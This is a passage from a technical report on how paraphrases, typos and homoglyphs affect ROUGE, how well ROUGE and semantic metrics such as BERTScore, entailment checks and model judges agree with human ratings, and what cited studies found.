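| Dataset and model | Change in ROUGE-1 | Relevance, original → paraphrased | Faithfulness, original → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, GPT-3.5 | +16.2% | 4.38 → 3.72 | 0.95 → 0.92 |
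| XSum, Llama-2 | −2.8% | 3.68 → 3.59 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| XSum, Mistral | −3.7% | 2.80 → 2.87 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| XSum, Dolly | +0.7% | 2.67 → 2.72 | 0.67 → 0.82 |
| Reddit, GPT-3.5 | −6.6% | 4.40 → 3.92 | 1.00 → 0.89 |
| Reddit, Llama-2 | −3.2% | 3.90 → 4.12 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Reddit, Mistral | −3.0% | 2.22 → 1.95 | 0.40 → 0.37 |
| Reddit, Dolly | −21.9% | 2.07 → 2.04 | 0.52 → 0.50 |

Averaged over the eight pairs, relevance fell from 3.27 to 3.12 and coherence from 3.46 to 3.39, while faithfulness stayed at 0.78. Almost all of the fall in relevance came from GPT-3.5, which may have changed between the two sets of summaries. For the other three models, average relevance was 2.89 before the paraphrase and 2.88 after.

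The ratings are too noisy to be conclusive. The XSum references are human-written and don't depend on the model, yet their average relevance rating ranged from 2.28 to 3.34 across the four groups of ratings. That spread is larger than any difference between a model's two summaries. The students also rated nothing from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the drop in ROUGE was most consistent. Still, the ratings clearly diverge from ROUGE in two cases. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 on XSum rose by 16.2% while its relevance fell by 0.66, and Dolly's ROUGE-1 on Reddit fell by 21.9% with almost no change in relevance.

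#### A model judge and an entailment score

Askari and colleagues also used G-Eval, in which a model judge (here GPT-3.5) estimates how likely a summary is to deserve each mark from 1 to 5. The judge compares the summary with the article, so words shared with the reference don't affect the result directly. The reference got the highest score in nine of the 16 combinations, the model's summary of the paraphrased article in four and its summary of the original in three. The summary of the paraphrased article scored higher than the summary of the original in eight combinations and lower in the other eight, and 14 of the 16 differences were smaller than 0.1.

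This is weak evidence that the summaries stayed equally good. Every average score is between 4.19 and 4.81, so the judge may have barely distinguished good summaries from poor ones. Askari and colleagues add that model judges tend to prefer longer summaries and their own writing. GPT-3.5 gave its own later summaries the higher score on all four datasets.

The last of these checks used MENLI, a metric that combines BERTScore with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Askari and colleagues gave entailment 30% of the weight. Llama-2's scores fell by 0.6% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 1.2% on XSum, 3.2% on News and 23.5% on Reddit. All four drops suggest some loss of content, but the Reddit figure is hard to believe because the students rated Llama-2's summaries of the paraphrased Reddit posts slightly higher than its original ones on all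 three criteria. MENLI counts contradictions as negative, so the original Reddit score may have been low enough to turn a modest change into a large percentage, but Askari and colleagues give only the percentages.

These studies give good evidence that paraphrasing CNN and Daily Mail articles lowers ROUGE, but little evidence that it makes the summaries worse.

### Paraphrasing whole articles and medical notes

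Li and colleagues paraphrased entire articles instead of selected sentences. This greatly changed the wording of the news summaries from their version of BART-base, but ROUGE-L changed by only 0.6%. When they trained BART-base with two rival methods, paraphrasing changed the wording about as much, but ROUGE-L changed by 1.8% with SMART and 8.7% with R3F.

These changes are much smaller than the 18.4% drop in BART's ROUGE-L found by Askari and colleagues, who reworded far less of each article. The paraphrasers may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues don't name theirs, and some paraphrasers change little. Askari and colleagues tried two ready-made ones whose sentences stayed closer to the originals (ROUGE-1 scores of 0.72 and 0.80) than Llama-2's did (0.61). The two studies also used different versions of BART, trained differently.

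In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used a cleaner comparison to study current open models. They had the models write the hospital-course section of a discharge summary from the notes on 300 hospital admissions. They added redundant notes to each record, either copied from earlier notes or rephrased by Qwen3.8-27B. The rephrased notes had a median word-level F1 of 0.65 with their sources, about the same overlap as Llama-2's paraphrases.

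For the main model tested, Google's Gemma-4-26B, rephrasing the added notes changed ROUGE-L by −0.07, −0.07 and 0.00 points on a 0–100 scale when those notes made up 10%, 25% and 50% of the record, respectively. BERTScore also barely changed. When the added notes were AI-written summaries of the record, ROUGE-L was up to 0.92 points lower than with the rephrased notes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the notes mattered rather than their wording.

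Their experiment doesn't contradict the one by Askari and colleagues, because the original notes stayed in the record. The model could still take its wording from them, so the paraphrase didn't remove the words shared with the reference. If a study rephrased the original notes as well, ROUGE might fall only because the input shared fewer words with the reference.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether ROUGE would detect a false addition. They rephrased a passage and then added a diagnosis to it as an unconfirmed possibility. When the added diagnosis was a common companion of the patient's main illness, it newly appeared in 25% of Gemma's summaries, but average ROUGE-L differed by only 0.02 points from the version that was only rephrased. ROUGE can therefore stay stable after a paraphrase even when the summaries change in a way that matters to a doctor.

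### Paraphrased questions

Multiple-choice tests, like those in the typo studies, avoid the shared-wording problem. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for OpenAI's GPT-5, both released in 2025. Word-level edits such as typos lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

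Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about as well and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers suspect that some models had memorized the older questions. If so, part of the drop would come from inflated scores on the original wording. They found only a weak link between the drop and the age of the tests, and it was not statistically significant, but models may also have memorized news articles that have been public for years.

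Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. The models in that study gave more than one answer across the six versions of a question in 15% to 30% of cases, even though they always chose the option they rated most probable. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their average accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. An average ROUGE score can likewise stay the same if some summaries gain matching words and others lose them.

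### How much summaries vary without a paraphrase

Some of these differences would appear even if nobody edited the input. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had a Llama model summarize one unchanged CNN/Daily Mail article 100 times with the same instructions. The summaries' BERTScores against the reference ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Averaging over thousands of articles removes most of this variation, but one pair of summaries isn't enough to tell whether the paraphrase changed the result for a single article.

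To separate the effect of a paraphrase from the ordinary variation between outputs, a researcher needs several outputs for each version of the input. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 30 open-ended prompts and four paraphrases of each, using a neural network to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and its paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore lowered the similarity by only 0.04, while repeated answers to an identical prompt were already 0.18 below a perfect match.

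## How ROUGE compares with human ratings

To find out whether a lower ROUGE score means a worse summary, researchers ask people to rate summaries and calculate how well the ratings agree with the scores, usually as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The result depends heavily on whether they average the scores before comparing them.

### Agreement about systems and about single summaries

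Suppose three summarizers, A, B and C, each summarize two articles, and readers rate the summaries from 1 to 5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1, ROUGE-1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Article 1, rating | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Article 2, ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Article 2, rating | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Average rating | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A common measure, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of summarizers and checks whether the scores and the ratings put the two in the same order. If there are no ties:

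tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A system-level correlation compares the averages in the last two rows. ROUGE and the human ratings put all three pairs of systems in the same order, so tau is 3/3, or 1. A summary-level correlation treats each article separately and then averages the results. On article 1, A has the higher rating but B has the higher ROUGE score, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The same happens with B and C on article 2, so tau is 0.33 there too, and so is the average. ROUGE therefore matches the human ranking of the systems overall, even though it puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order on each article.

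A robustness test normally reports the change in an average score over many articles. System-level correlation is therefore the better guide, with the clean and edited outputs treated as two systems. Summary-level correlation matters when someone wants to know which summaries an edit damaged. Some studies use a third method, calculating one correlation over all the individual outputs.

### Systems with nearly equal scores

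Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, argue that the usual system-level correlations overstate how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings because they include many pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. In practice, researchers compare systems with similar scores. In 23 papers from 2020 and 2021, the two best models on CNN and Daily Mail articles differed by an average of only 0.49 ROUGE-1 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

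Deutsch and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlation using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other. They used two existing collections of human ratings, each covering 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. In SummEval, people rated the relevance of summaries from 16 systems. In REALSumm, which has 25 systems, people checked how many facts from the reference each summary contained. The ROUGE scores came from all 11,490 test articles, as they would in a normal paper. The percentages below convert each tau into the share of pairs that ROUGE-1 ranked as people did, ignoring ties:

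| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 (73%) | 0.73 (87%) |
| Within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points | 0.08 (54%) | 0.00 (50%) |

For score differences as small as those researchers usually report, ROUGE-1 matched human ratings about as often as a coin toss would. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs. Its correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.77 across all pairs, but 0.42 among the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores.

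The near-zero figures are uncertain. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those pairs are within 0.5 points. Ordering 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly would give a tau of 0.08, and ordering two more correctly would raise it to 0.25. The human ratings are also noisy. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the rated articles, the human rankings from different samples correlated at only about 0.80 to 0.85. If two systems are almost equally good, their order in the ratings may be due to chance, which no metric could predict. Deutsch and colleagues accept that this makes firm conclusions difficult and describe the figures as their best estimates.

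Scoring more articles doesn't solve the problem. With all 11,490 articles, the ranking of systems by ROUGE hardly changed from one random sample to the next. A half-point difference in ROUGE can therefore be statistically reliable and still not predict which system people would prefer.

### A drop of one point and a drop of fifteen

According to Deutsch and colleagues, ROUGE ranks systems correctly when they are 5 to 10 points apart, and most of its overall correlation with human ratings comes from such pairs. If the same applied to one model before and after an edit, a one-point drop would be weak evidence that the summaries got worse, and a fifteen-point drop would be strong evidence. It would be doubtful that GPT-4o's summaries got worse when it lost 2 to 4 points on patents with typos and replaced words. The 7.3 points that the summarizer R3F lost on news articles with SummAttacker's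 synonyms would probably reflect real harm.

But each of these pairs was two systems summarizing the same articles, whereas a robustness test compares one system's summaries of two versions of each article. This makes a small drop somewhat more believable. Two systems may differ in length and style, which changes their ROUGE scores even if readers like them equally, while a single system's length and style mostly stay the same. A typo is also unlikely to improve a summary, so there is reason to expect a drop in advance, whereas there is usually no such reason to expect one of two systems to be better.

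A large drop in ROUGE is weaker evidence of a worse summary after an edit than between two ordinary systems, because some edits change the wording of the output in ways that normal summarizers don't. Copying one Cyrillic letter lowered the score of the sentence about the peace deal by 14 points, and paraphrasing the sentence about the swimming pool lowered its score by 48 points without removing a fact. SummEval and REALSumm didn't test systems on text with foreign letters or reworded key sentences, so their results can't show how often a fifteen-point drop has such a harmless cause.

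### The choice of reference

A ROUGE score also depends on who wrote the reference. Casola and colleagues studied this with three datasets that have several human-written summaries per text. SummEval has 11 for each of its 100 news articles, GUMSum has five for each of 48 texts in 12 genres, and DUC 2004 has four for most of its 489 news articles. They picked one reference per text at random, ranked the summarization systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings:

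| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC 2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means that two rankings disagree on about a quarter of system pairs, even though the outputs are identical and people wrote every reference. In the worst case on SummEval, two ROUGE-1 rankings were practically unrelated (tau = −0.04). The rankings on DUC 2004 were much steadier, perhaps because its summaries have at most 75 characters. The results for GUMSum and DUC 2004 cover only four systems, so they are less informative than those for SummEval.

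ROUGE is more stable with more references, but most summarization datasets have only one. With several references, the final score can be either the highest or the average of the scores against each one. Using the highest score, ROUGE needed five to ten references on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging worked better, and ROUGE-L overtook BERTScore once there were more than three references.

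Casola and colleagues also scored each human-written summary against the others for the same text. On SummEval, ROUGE-L averaged only 28.5 points. The highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the human summaries of one article were typically about 35 points apart, while the scores of the models' outputs for one article spanned less than 20. A fifteen-point difference between two summaries of a single article is therefore well within the range among human summaries. An average difference of fifteen points over thousands of articles means much more, because variation between individual summaries largely cancels out.

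The standard CNN and Daily Mail references are especially questionable. They are highlights that the news sites published with their articles, and earlier critics found that some contain facts missing from the article or refer to other articles. When Casola and colleagues compared these highlights with ten summaries written specifically for the same articles, the highlights scored lower on overlap metrics than the outputs of almost every model. Many of the robustness studies described earlier used these highlights as references.

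A before-and-after test scores both outputs against the same reference, so the choice of reference can't by itself create a drop, but it can change the drop's size. If an edit makes the model write "shut" instead of "close", the output loses a match with a reference that uses "close" and gains one with a reference that uses "shut". The choice of reference could also change which of two models appears more robust. If a dataset has several references, a researcher can calculate the drop separately for each and see whether it persists.

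#### Ratings of newer models

Casola and colleagues tested whether ROUGE agrees with people about the outputs of language models by having three master's students rate summaries that Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two small open models wrote of the GUMSum texts. The ratings had weak or no correlation with ROUGE and the other metrics, including BERTScore and BLEURT. Adding references had improved the correlations for SummEval's older systems, but here it made no difference or slightly lowered them.

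One reason may be that nearly all the summaries were good. Each model averaged more than 4 out of 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and most of these averages were higher than those of the human-written summaries. If the ratings barely differ, even a good metric will correlate poorly with them. ROUGE could correlate better in a robustness test, because a harmful edit might produce some clearly bad summaries. But if the model is robust, its summaries will be good both before and after the edits, and ROUGE performed worst when the summaries were good.

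### Eight languages and the effect of tokenization

In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine and colleagues extend the comparison to languages other than English. They collected summaries of news articles in eight languages from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and had people rate them for coherence and completeness. They damaged a third of the summaries because the ratings in an earlier trial had varied too little to show a correlation. The table shows Pearson correlations with coherence over individual summaries. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

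| Language | ROUGE-L, standard | ROUGE-L, multilingual tokenizer | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Yoruba | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ukrainian | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hebrew | −0.26 | 0.46 | −0.21 |

In Hebrew, the standard ROUGE program tended to give higher scores to summaries that people rated lower. Switching to the tokenizer of a multilingual version of BERT, which cuts words into smaller pieces, reversed this. Hebrew attaches words such as "the" and "and" to the next word, so two texts can use the same noun without sharing a whole word. In the other seven languages, switching tokenizers changed the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.15, and lowered it in four of them.

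Partial matching can't be the whole explanation for Hebrew, because chrF also gives credit for parts of words and its correlation was negative too. The published Hebrew coherence ratings have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which is impossible on the stated scale from 1 to 4, so the Hebrew raters may have used a different scale. That wouldn't affect the correlations within Hebrew, but it would distort the paper's headline figures, which combine Hebrew with Arabic. For chrF, the combined correlation is −0.46, lower than for either language alone.

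These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's general warning about languages with complex word forms, because Arabic has them too and its correlations were weak but positive. A robustness study in a language other than English should still check its tokenizer against a few human ratings, since the Hebrew example suggests that the choice of tokenizer can determine whether a falling score means better or worse text.

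### Where ROUGE agrees better with people

Other studies are more favourable to ROUGE. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) introduced REALSumm and used its human scores to compare eight metrics, when newer ones seemed superior. ROUGE-2 agreed with the human scores significantly better than all the others, both for systems that write their own sentences and for all 25 systems together. MoverScore, a semantic metric that had been among the best on older data, did much worse.

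ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings was 0.73 on REALSumm but only 0.45 on SummEval, perhaps because REALSumm's rating method, like ROUGE, rewards what a summary shares with one reference. The researchers divided each reference into short facts, and crowd workers marked which of them a summary contained. One reference, about a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto, had 13 facts, and BART's summary contained seven. BART also wrote that Thomas Müller had become the highest-scoring German since the competition took its current form in 1992. The reference doesn't give that date, so the claim earned no credit.

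Bhandari and colleagues also found that ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with the ratings among the best systems that write their own sentences. This is consistent with the near-zero result for close pairs, because systems that people rate highly can still have quite different ROUGE scores. Among the best systems of all kinds, no metric stayed correlated with the ratings.

#### German law exams

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) report a more recent result in ROUGE's favour in *BenGER*, a test of legal reasoning in German. For each of 15 exam cases, they selected one answer by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three graders marked each of the 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. ROUGE correlated with the average grade at 0.68, BLEU at 0.70 and METEOR at 0.72. A neural measure of sentence similarity, available for 22 of the answers, correlated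 at only 0.32.

With 45 answers, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE's correlation runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, so the correlation is clearly positive but not precisely estimated. Several features of the task favour word matching. German law students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply it to the facts and conclude, in that order, so good answers share set phrases and refer to the same statutes. The graders also had the reference solution to consult. Longer answers may have earned both better grades and more matches, although Nagl and colleagues report that adjusting for length weakened the correlation without removing it.

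The answers also differed widely in quality, so many pairs were easy to rank. Nagl and colleagues used a model judge that agreed fairly well with the graders to check ROUGE on thousands more answers by language models. ROUGE's correlation with the judge's scores was 0.52 for published exam cases and only 0.25 for short questions about legal principles.

#### Better references

*BLEUBERI* (2025) supports using overlap metrics for a different task, answering users' requests. It compares BLEU with reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. With references written by language models, BLEU agreed with human preferences almost as well as leading reward models did. Its agreement improved with more references, particularly if stronger models had written them. This suggests that ROUGE's poor record comes partly from using a single mediocre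 reference. However, the experiment tested BLEU, and it measured agreement with people's preferences between two different answers, not whether a metric can detect that an edit has damaged an answer.

Document length also seems to matter. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compares 14 metrics on seven datasets. In that comparison, ROUGE-L correlated moderately with human ratings of SummEval's news summaries (Kendall's tau of 0.55), but overlap metrics failed badly on long documents. The evidence for ROUGE is therefore strongest when the reference is good and acceptable outputs closely resemble it, and news highlights don't reliably meet either condition.

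### Rating the edited input as well as the output

The studies so far compare different systems or writers. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) come closest to this report's question in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, because they had people rate texts before and after adversarial edits. They studied translation into English from French, German and Czech.

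Because an edit that changes the meaning of the source ought to change the output too, they require a valid attack to be "meaning-preserving on the source side, but meaning-destroying on the target side", where the target is the model's output. Their measure of damage, the relative decrease, is the relative drop in the output's score against a reference translation, with any rise counted as 0. They then add the similarity between the clean and edited source, on a scale from 0 to 1:

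success = source similarity + relative decrease

A success score above 1 means that the output lost a larger share of its score than the source lost in similarity. Suppose an edit leaves a source similarity of 0.90 and lowers the output's score from 0.50 to 0.40. The relative decrease is 0.20, so the success score is 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10. If the source similarity were only 0.70, the same decrease would give a success score of 0.90, and the attack would fail.

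Michel and colleagues used this to compare three ways of changing up to three words in a sentence. In each case, a program looked for the changes most likely to mislead the model. It could use any word in the vocabulary, only words that the model represents similarly to the original, or only misspellings with swapped letters. These are the results for one of their French-to-English models, with chrF as the measure of similarity on both sides:

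| Permitted change | Source similarity | Relative decrease | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Similar word | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Swapped letters | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Replacing words freely did the most damage to the translation, but also to the source. In one example, it changed "why do this?" to "building do this?". Swapping letters harmed the translation nearly as much while leaving the source easier to recognise, and it was the only type of edit whose average success was consistently above 1.

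One weakness of using the formula with ROUGE is that it counts every rise in score as 0, so random changes don't cancel out. If one output falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and another rises from 0.40 to 0.44, the average relative decrease is 5%, although the average score hasn't changed. Another weakness is that overlap is a poor measure of whether a paraphrase preserves the source's meaning. Llama-2's paraphrased sentences scored only 0.61 on ROUGE-1 against the originals, so the formula would penalise them even if they were faithful.

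Even when an edit is suitable, the score can miss the error it causes. In one of the paper's examples, the French for "it was in July 1969" contained two misspelt words that a reader could easily understand. The model translated the clean sentence as "This was in July 1969" but the misspelt one as "This is. in 1969", losing the month. The chrF score, measured against the reference "This is from July, 1969", did not fall, so the relative decrease was 0 and the paper lists the attack as unsuccessful.

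#### How well the metrics matched the ratings

To choose a metric, Michel and colleagues collected human ratings for one French-to-English model. People compared 900 pairs of clean and edited French sentences, with 300 pairs for each type of edit. They also compared 1,200 pairs of English sentences, each consisting of a reference and a translation by the model. In 900 of these the model had translated an edited sentence, and in 300 a clean one. The raters scored similarity of meaning from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially equal and well written). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. The Pearson correlations were:

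| Texts compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and edited French source | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| English reference and output | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

chrF did best on both sides, although its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.50 is still modest, since it means that chrF accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

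chrF copes better with typos because it gives a misspelt word partial credit. For example, "killed" and "kileld" share all six letters, three of their five two-letter strings ("ki", "il" and "le") and one of their four three-letter strings ("kil"). A reader who recognises the word would also want only a small penalty.

chrF was less accurate on typos than on replaced words. For the French pairs with swapped letters alone, its correlation with human ratings was 0.38, compared with about 0.60 for replaced words, though this was still higher than METEOR's 0.32 and BLEU's 0.27. Matching characters can also reward the wrong word. Like the version of pyrouge that counts characters as words, chrF would penalise "lawful" more than "illegal" in the court example.

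#### From translated sentences to long summaries

Michel and colleagues tested BLEU, METEOR and chrF, but not ROUGE. Their results may not hold for ROUGE, because each of these metrics matches texts differently.

Translation also gives a model less freedom than summarization. Two good translations of a sentence must express the same content, so a large loss of overlap often means that something went wrong. A good summary may score low only because the model chose different facts from the reference. The raters in the translation study compared each output with the reference. For a summary, readers would also need to check it against the article, because a correct fact that the reference omits isn't an error.

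The benefit of character matching probably shrinks in longer texts too. One misspelling affects a large part of a six-word sentence but little of a 100-word summary, where the choice of content affects the score much more. Current models also correct many typos instead of copying them, which leaves fewer misspelled words for chrF to partly match. On the summaries in *Beyond N-Grams*, chrF was no better than ROUGE-L overall.

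## Combining ROUGE with semantic metrics, model judges and human readers

BERTScore, entailment checks and model judges are all meant to measure whether an edit changed the meaning of the output and not just its wording. For all three, a harmless paraphrase should leave the score about the same, and a false negation should lower it sharply. A copied homoglyph should not change the score, because a reader can't see the difference.

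### How BERTScore works

BERTScore gets its context-dependent vectors, one for each token, from a language model such as BERT. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, then calculate the score in three steps:

1. Measure the similarity of every output token to every reference token. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
2. Match each token to the most similar token in the other text. Several tokens can share one match.
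3. Average the similarities. The average over the reference's tokens is recall, the average over the output's tokens is precision, and F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

The BERTScore paper compares two sentences with the reference "people like foreign cars". ROUGE-1 gives "people like visiting places abroad" a score of 2 × 2/(5 + 4), or 0.44, but gives the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", only 2 × 1/(4 + 4), or 0.25. BERTScore is meant to rank the paraphrase higher, because "imported" and "foreign" have similar vectors.

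Zhang and colleagues tested several metrics on pairs of questions, some of which were true paraphrases. They measured the chance that a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs, BERTScore reached 0.76 and ROUGE-L 0.74. On pairs with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", ROUGE-L fell to 0.54 and BERTScore to 0.69, so BERTScore still got about three comparisons in ten wrong.

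Negation is harder, because opposites occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. Suppose the reference is "the deal was legal". Using invented similarities, the four words in "the accord was lawful" might have best matches of 0.96, 0.84, 0.95 and 0.89, averaging 0.91. Those in "the deal was illegal" might have 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.84, averaging 0.93. The false sentence scores higher because its other words match better, even though "illegal" is further from "legal" than "lawful" is.

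*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) traces the problem to BERT itself. It describes an experiment in which BERT had to name a thing's category and gave the correct one even when the sentence said the thing did not belong to it. Small factual changes can even raise BERTScore. When He and colleagues searched for harmful edits that BERTScore would not penalise, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised one text's score by 0.28%.

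Homoglyphs disturb BERTScore because its language model splits the altered word into unfamiliar pieces. Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) found in *Layer or Representation Space* that the correlation between such metrics and human ratings can fall as text gets noisier. Using vectors from the language model's first layer made the metrics more robust, and the most robust versions used first-layer vectors for characters instead of word pieces. Converting homoglyphs to the characters they resemble before scoring avoids the problem.

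BERTScore's narrow range also makes relative drops misleading. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that subtracts the average score of random sentence pairs:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 turns a fall in score from 0.90 to 0.88 into a fall from 0.50 to 0.40. The relative drop for the same two outputs grows from 2% to 20%.

### How an entailment check works

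An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. These three probabilities add up to 1. If the premise is "the court ruled that the deal was legal", then "the deal was lawful" follows, "the deal was illegal" contradicts it, and "the deal was popular" does neither. A simple score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction.

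The choice of premise determines what the check measures. With the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, the model tests whether the article supports the summary, so leaving out a fact does not lower the score. With the summary as the premise and a human reference as the hypothesis, the model tests whether the summary contains the reference's facts, so omissions lower the score. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) found that this second arrangement worked best for summaries with a reference.

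They also built a difficult test in which each metric had to give a correct paraphrase a higher score than a nearly identical text with an error. For example, the reference is "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year." One candidate writes the sum as "one hundred billion dollars" and the other changes it to "$814 billion". ROUGE-1 is 2 × 10/(13 + 11), or 0.83, for the correct sentence and 2 × 10/(11 + 11), or 0.91, for the wrong one. On translations, the metrics chose correctly this often:

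| Metric | All errors | Errors of meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| Entailment metrics | 85.0–86.6% | 92.1–92.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so ROUGE scored the wrong text higher in most cases. The test's design partly explains this, because it pairs the correct text that has the least overlap with the wrong text that has the most.

The entailment metrics did little better than chance when the error was a misspelling, jumbled word order or bad grammar. This isn't a serious fault for spelling, because a typo that leaves the meaning intact shouldn't change a score for meaning. But an entailment check can't replace a check of the language. The test didn't include homoglyphs, so it is safer to convert them before scoring here too.

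Long articles are also difficult, because researchers train most entailment models on pairs of single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits both article and summary into sentences, scores the pairs and combines the results. On six datasets of correct and incorrect summaries, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, which was 5 points better than earlier work but still wrong about a quarter of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of summary, so guessing gets 50%.

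### How a model judge is prompted

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses a typical prompt. It tells the judge to rate a summary from 1 to 5 and to reply with a single digit. It then describes one criterion, such as coherence, and supplies the article and the summary. Instead of taking the digit itself, Narayanan reads the probability that the judge gives to each one and calculates the average:

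score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is the weighted average, 4.2. This average can reveal changes too small to turn a 4 into a 3. With another kind of prompt, the judge picks the better of two summaries of the same article.

Because this judge compares the summary with the article, paraphrasing the output should make no difference. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks. Paraphrasing generally affected them less than changes to blank lines, spaces and indentation did. But when the judges had to score school essays from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of the ten paraphrased essays, so its 40% accuracy is a very rough figure. Across all the essay tests,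 the judges were usually off by less than a point, with average errors between 0.23 and 0.48. Dev and colleagues suggest that typos would affect judges more than paraphrases, but they tested changes to layout, not spelling.

Judges should penalise negation heavily, and some do. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) used GPT-4o to insert a single error into each of many news summaries, then had Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained to grade text, rate them. Themis typically gave 2 out of 5 to summaries with a wrong name or a reversed statement, and 3 to those with a wrong number or a spelling mistake. A judge's overall rating can therefore fall as easily because of a copied typo as because of a false figure, which is a reason to ask about facts and language separately.

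These ratings cover only the summaries whose rating changed, so they don't measure how often the judges missed an error. For Llama-3-8B, the general model that Themis was built from, the rating changed in only about 39% of cases.

Homoglyphs can disturb a model judge as well as the summarizer, because both models' tokenizers split the altered words. ROUGE doesn't have this problem. Converting the homoglyphs to ordinary letters in everything the judge reads prevents it.

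### Can these scores replace ROUGE?

Model judges are the most obvious replacement for ROUGE because they need no reference and can use the whole article. Several studies from 2026 show why their scores need checking too.

#### A preference for machine-written summaries

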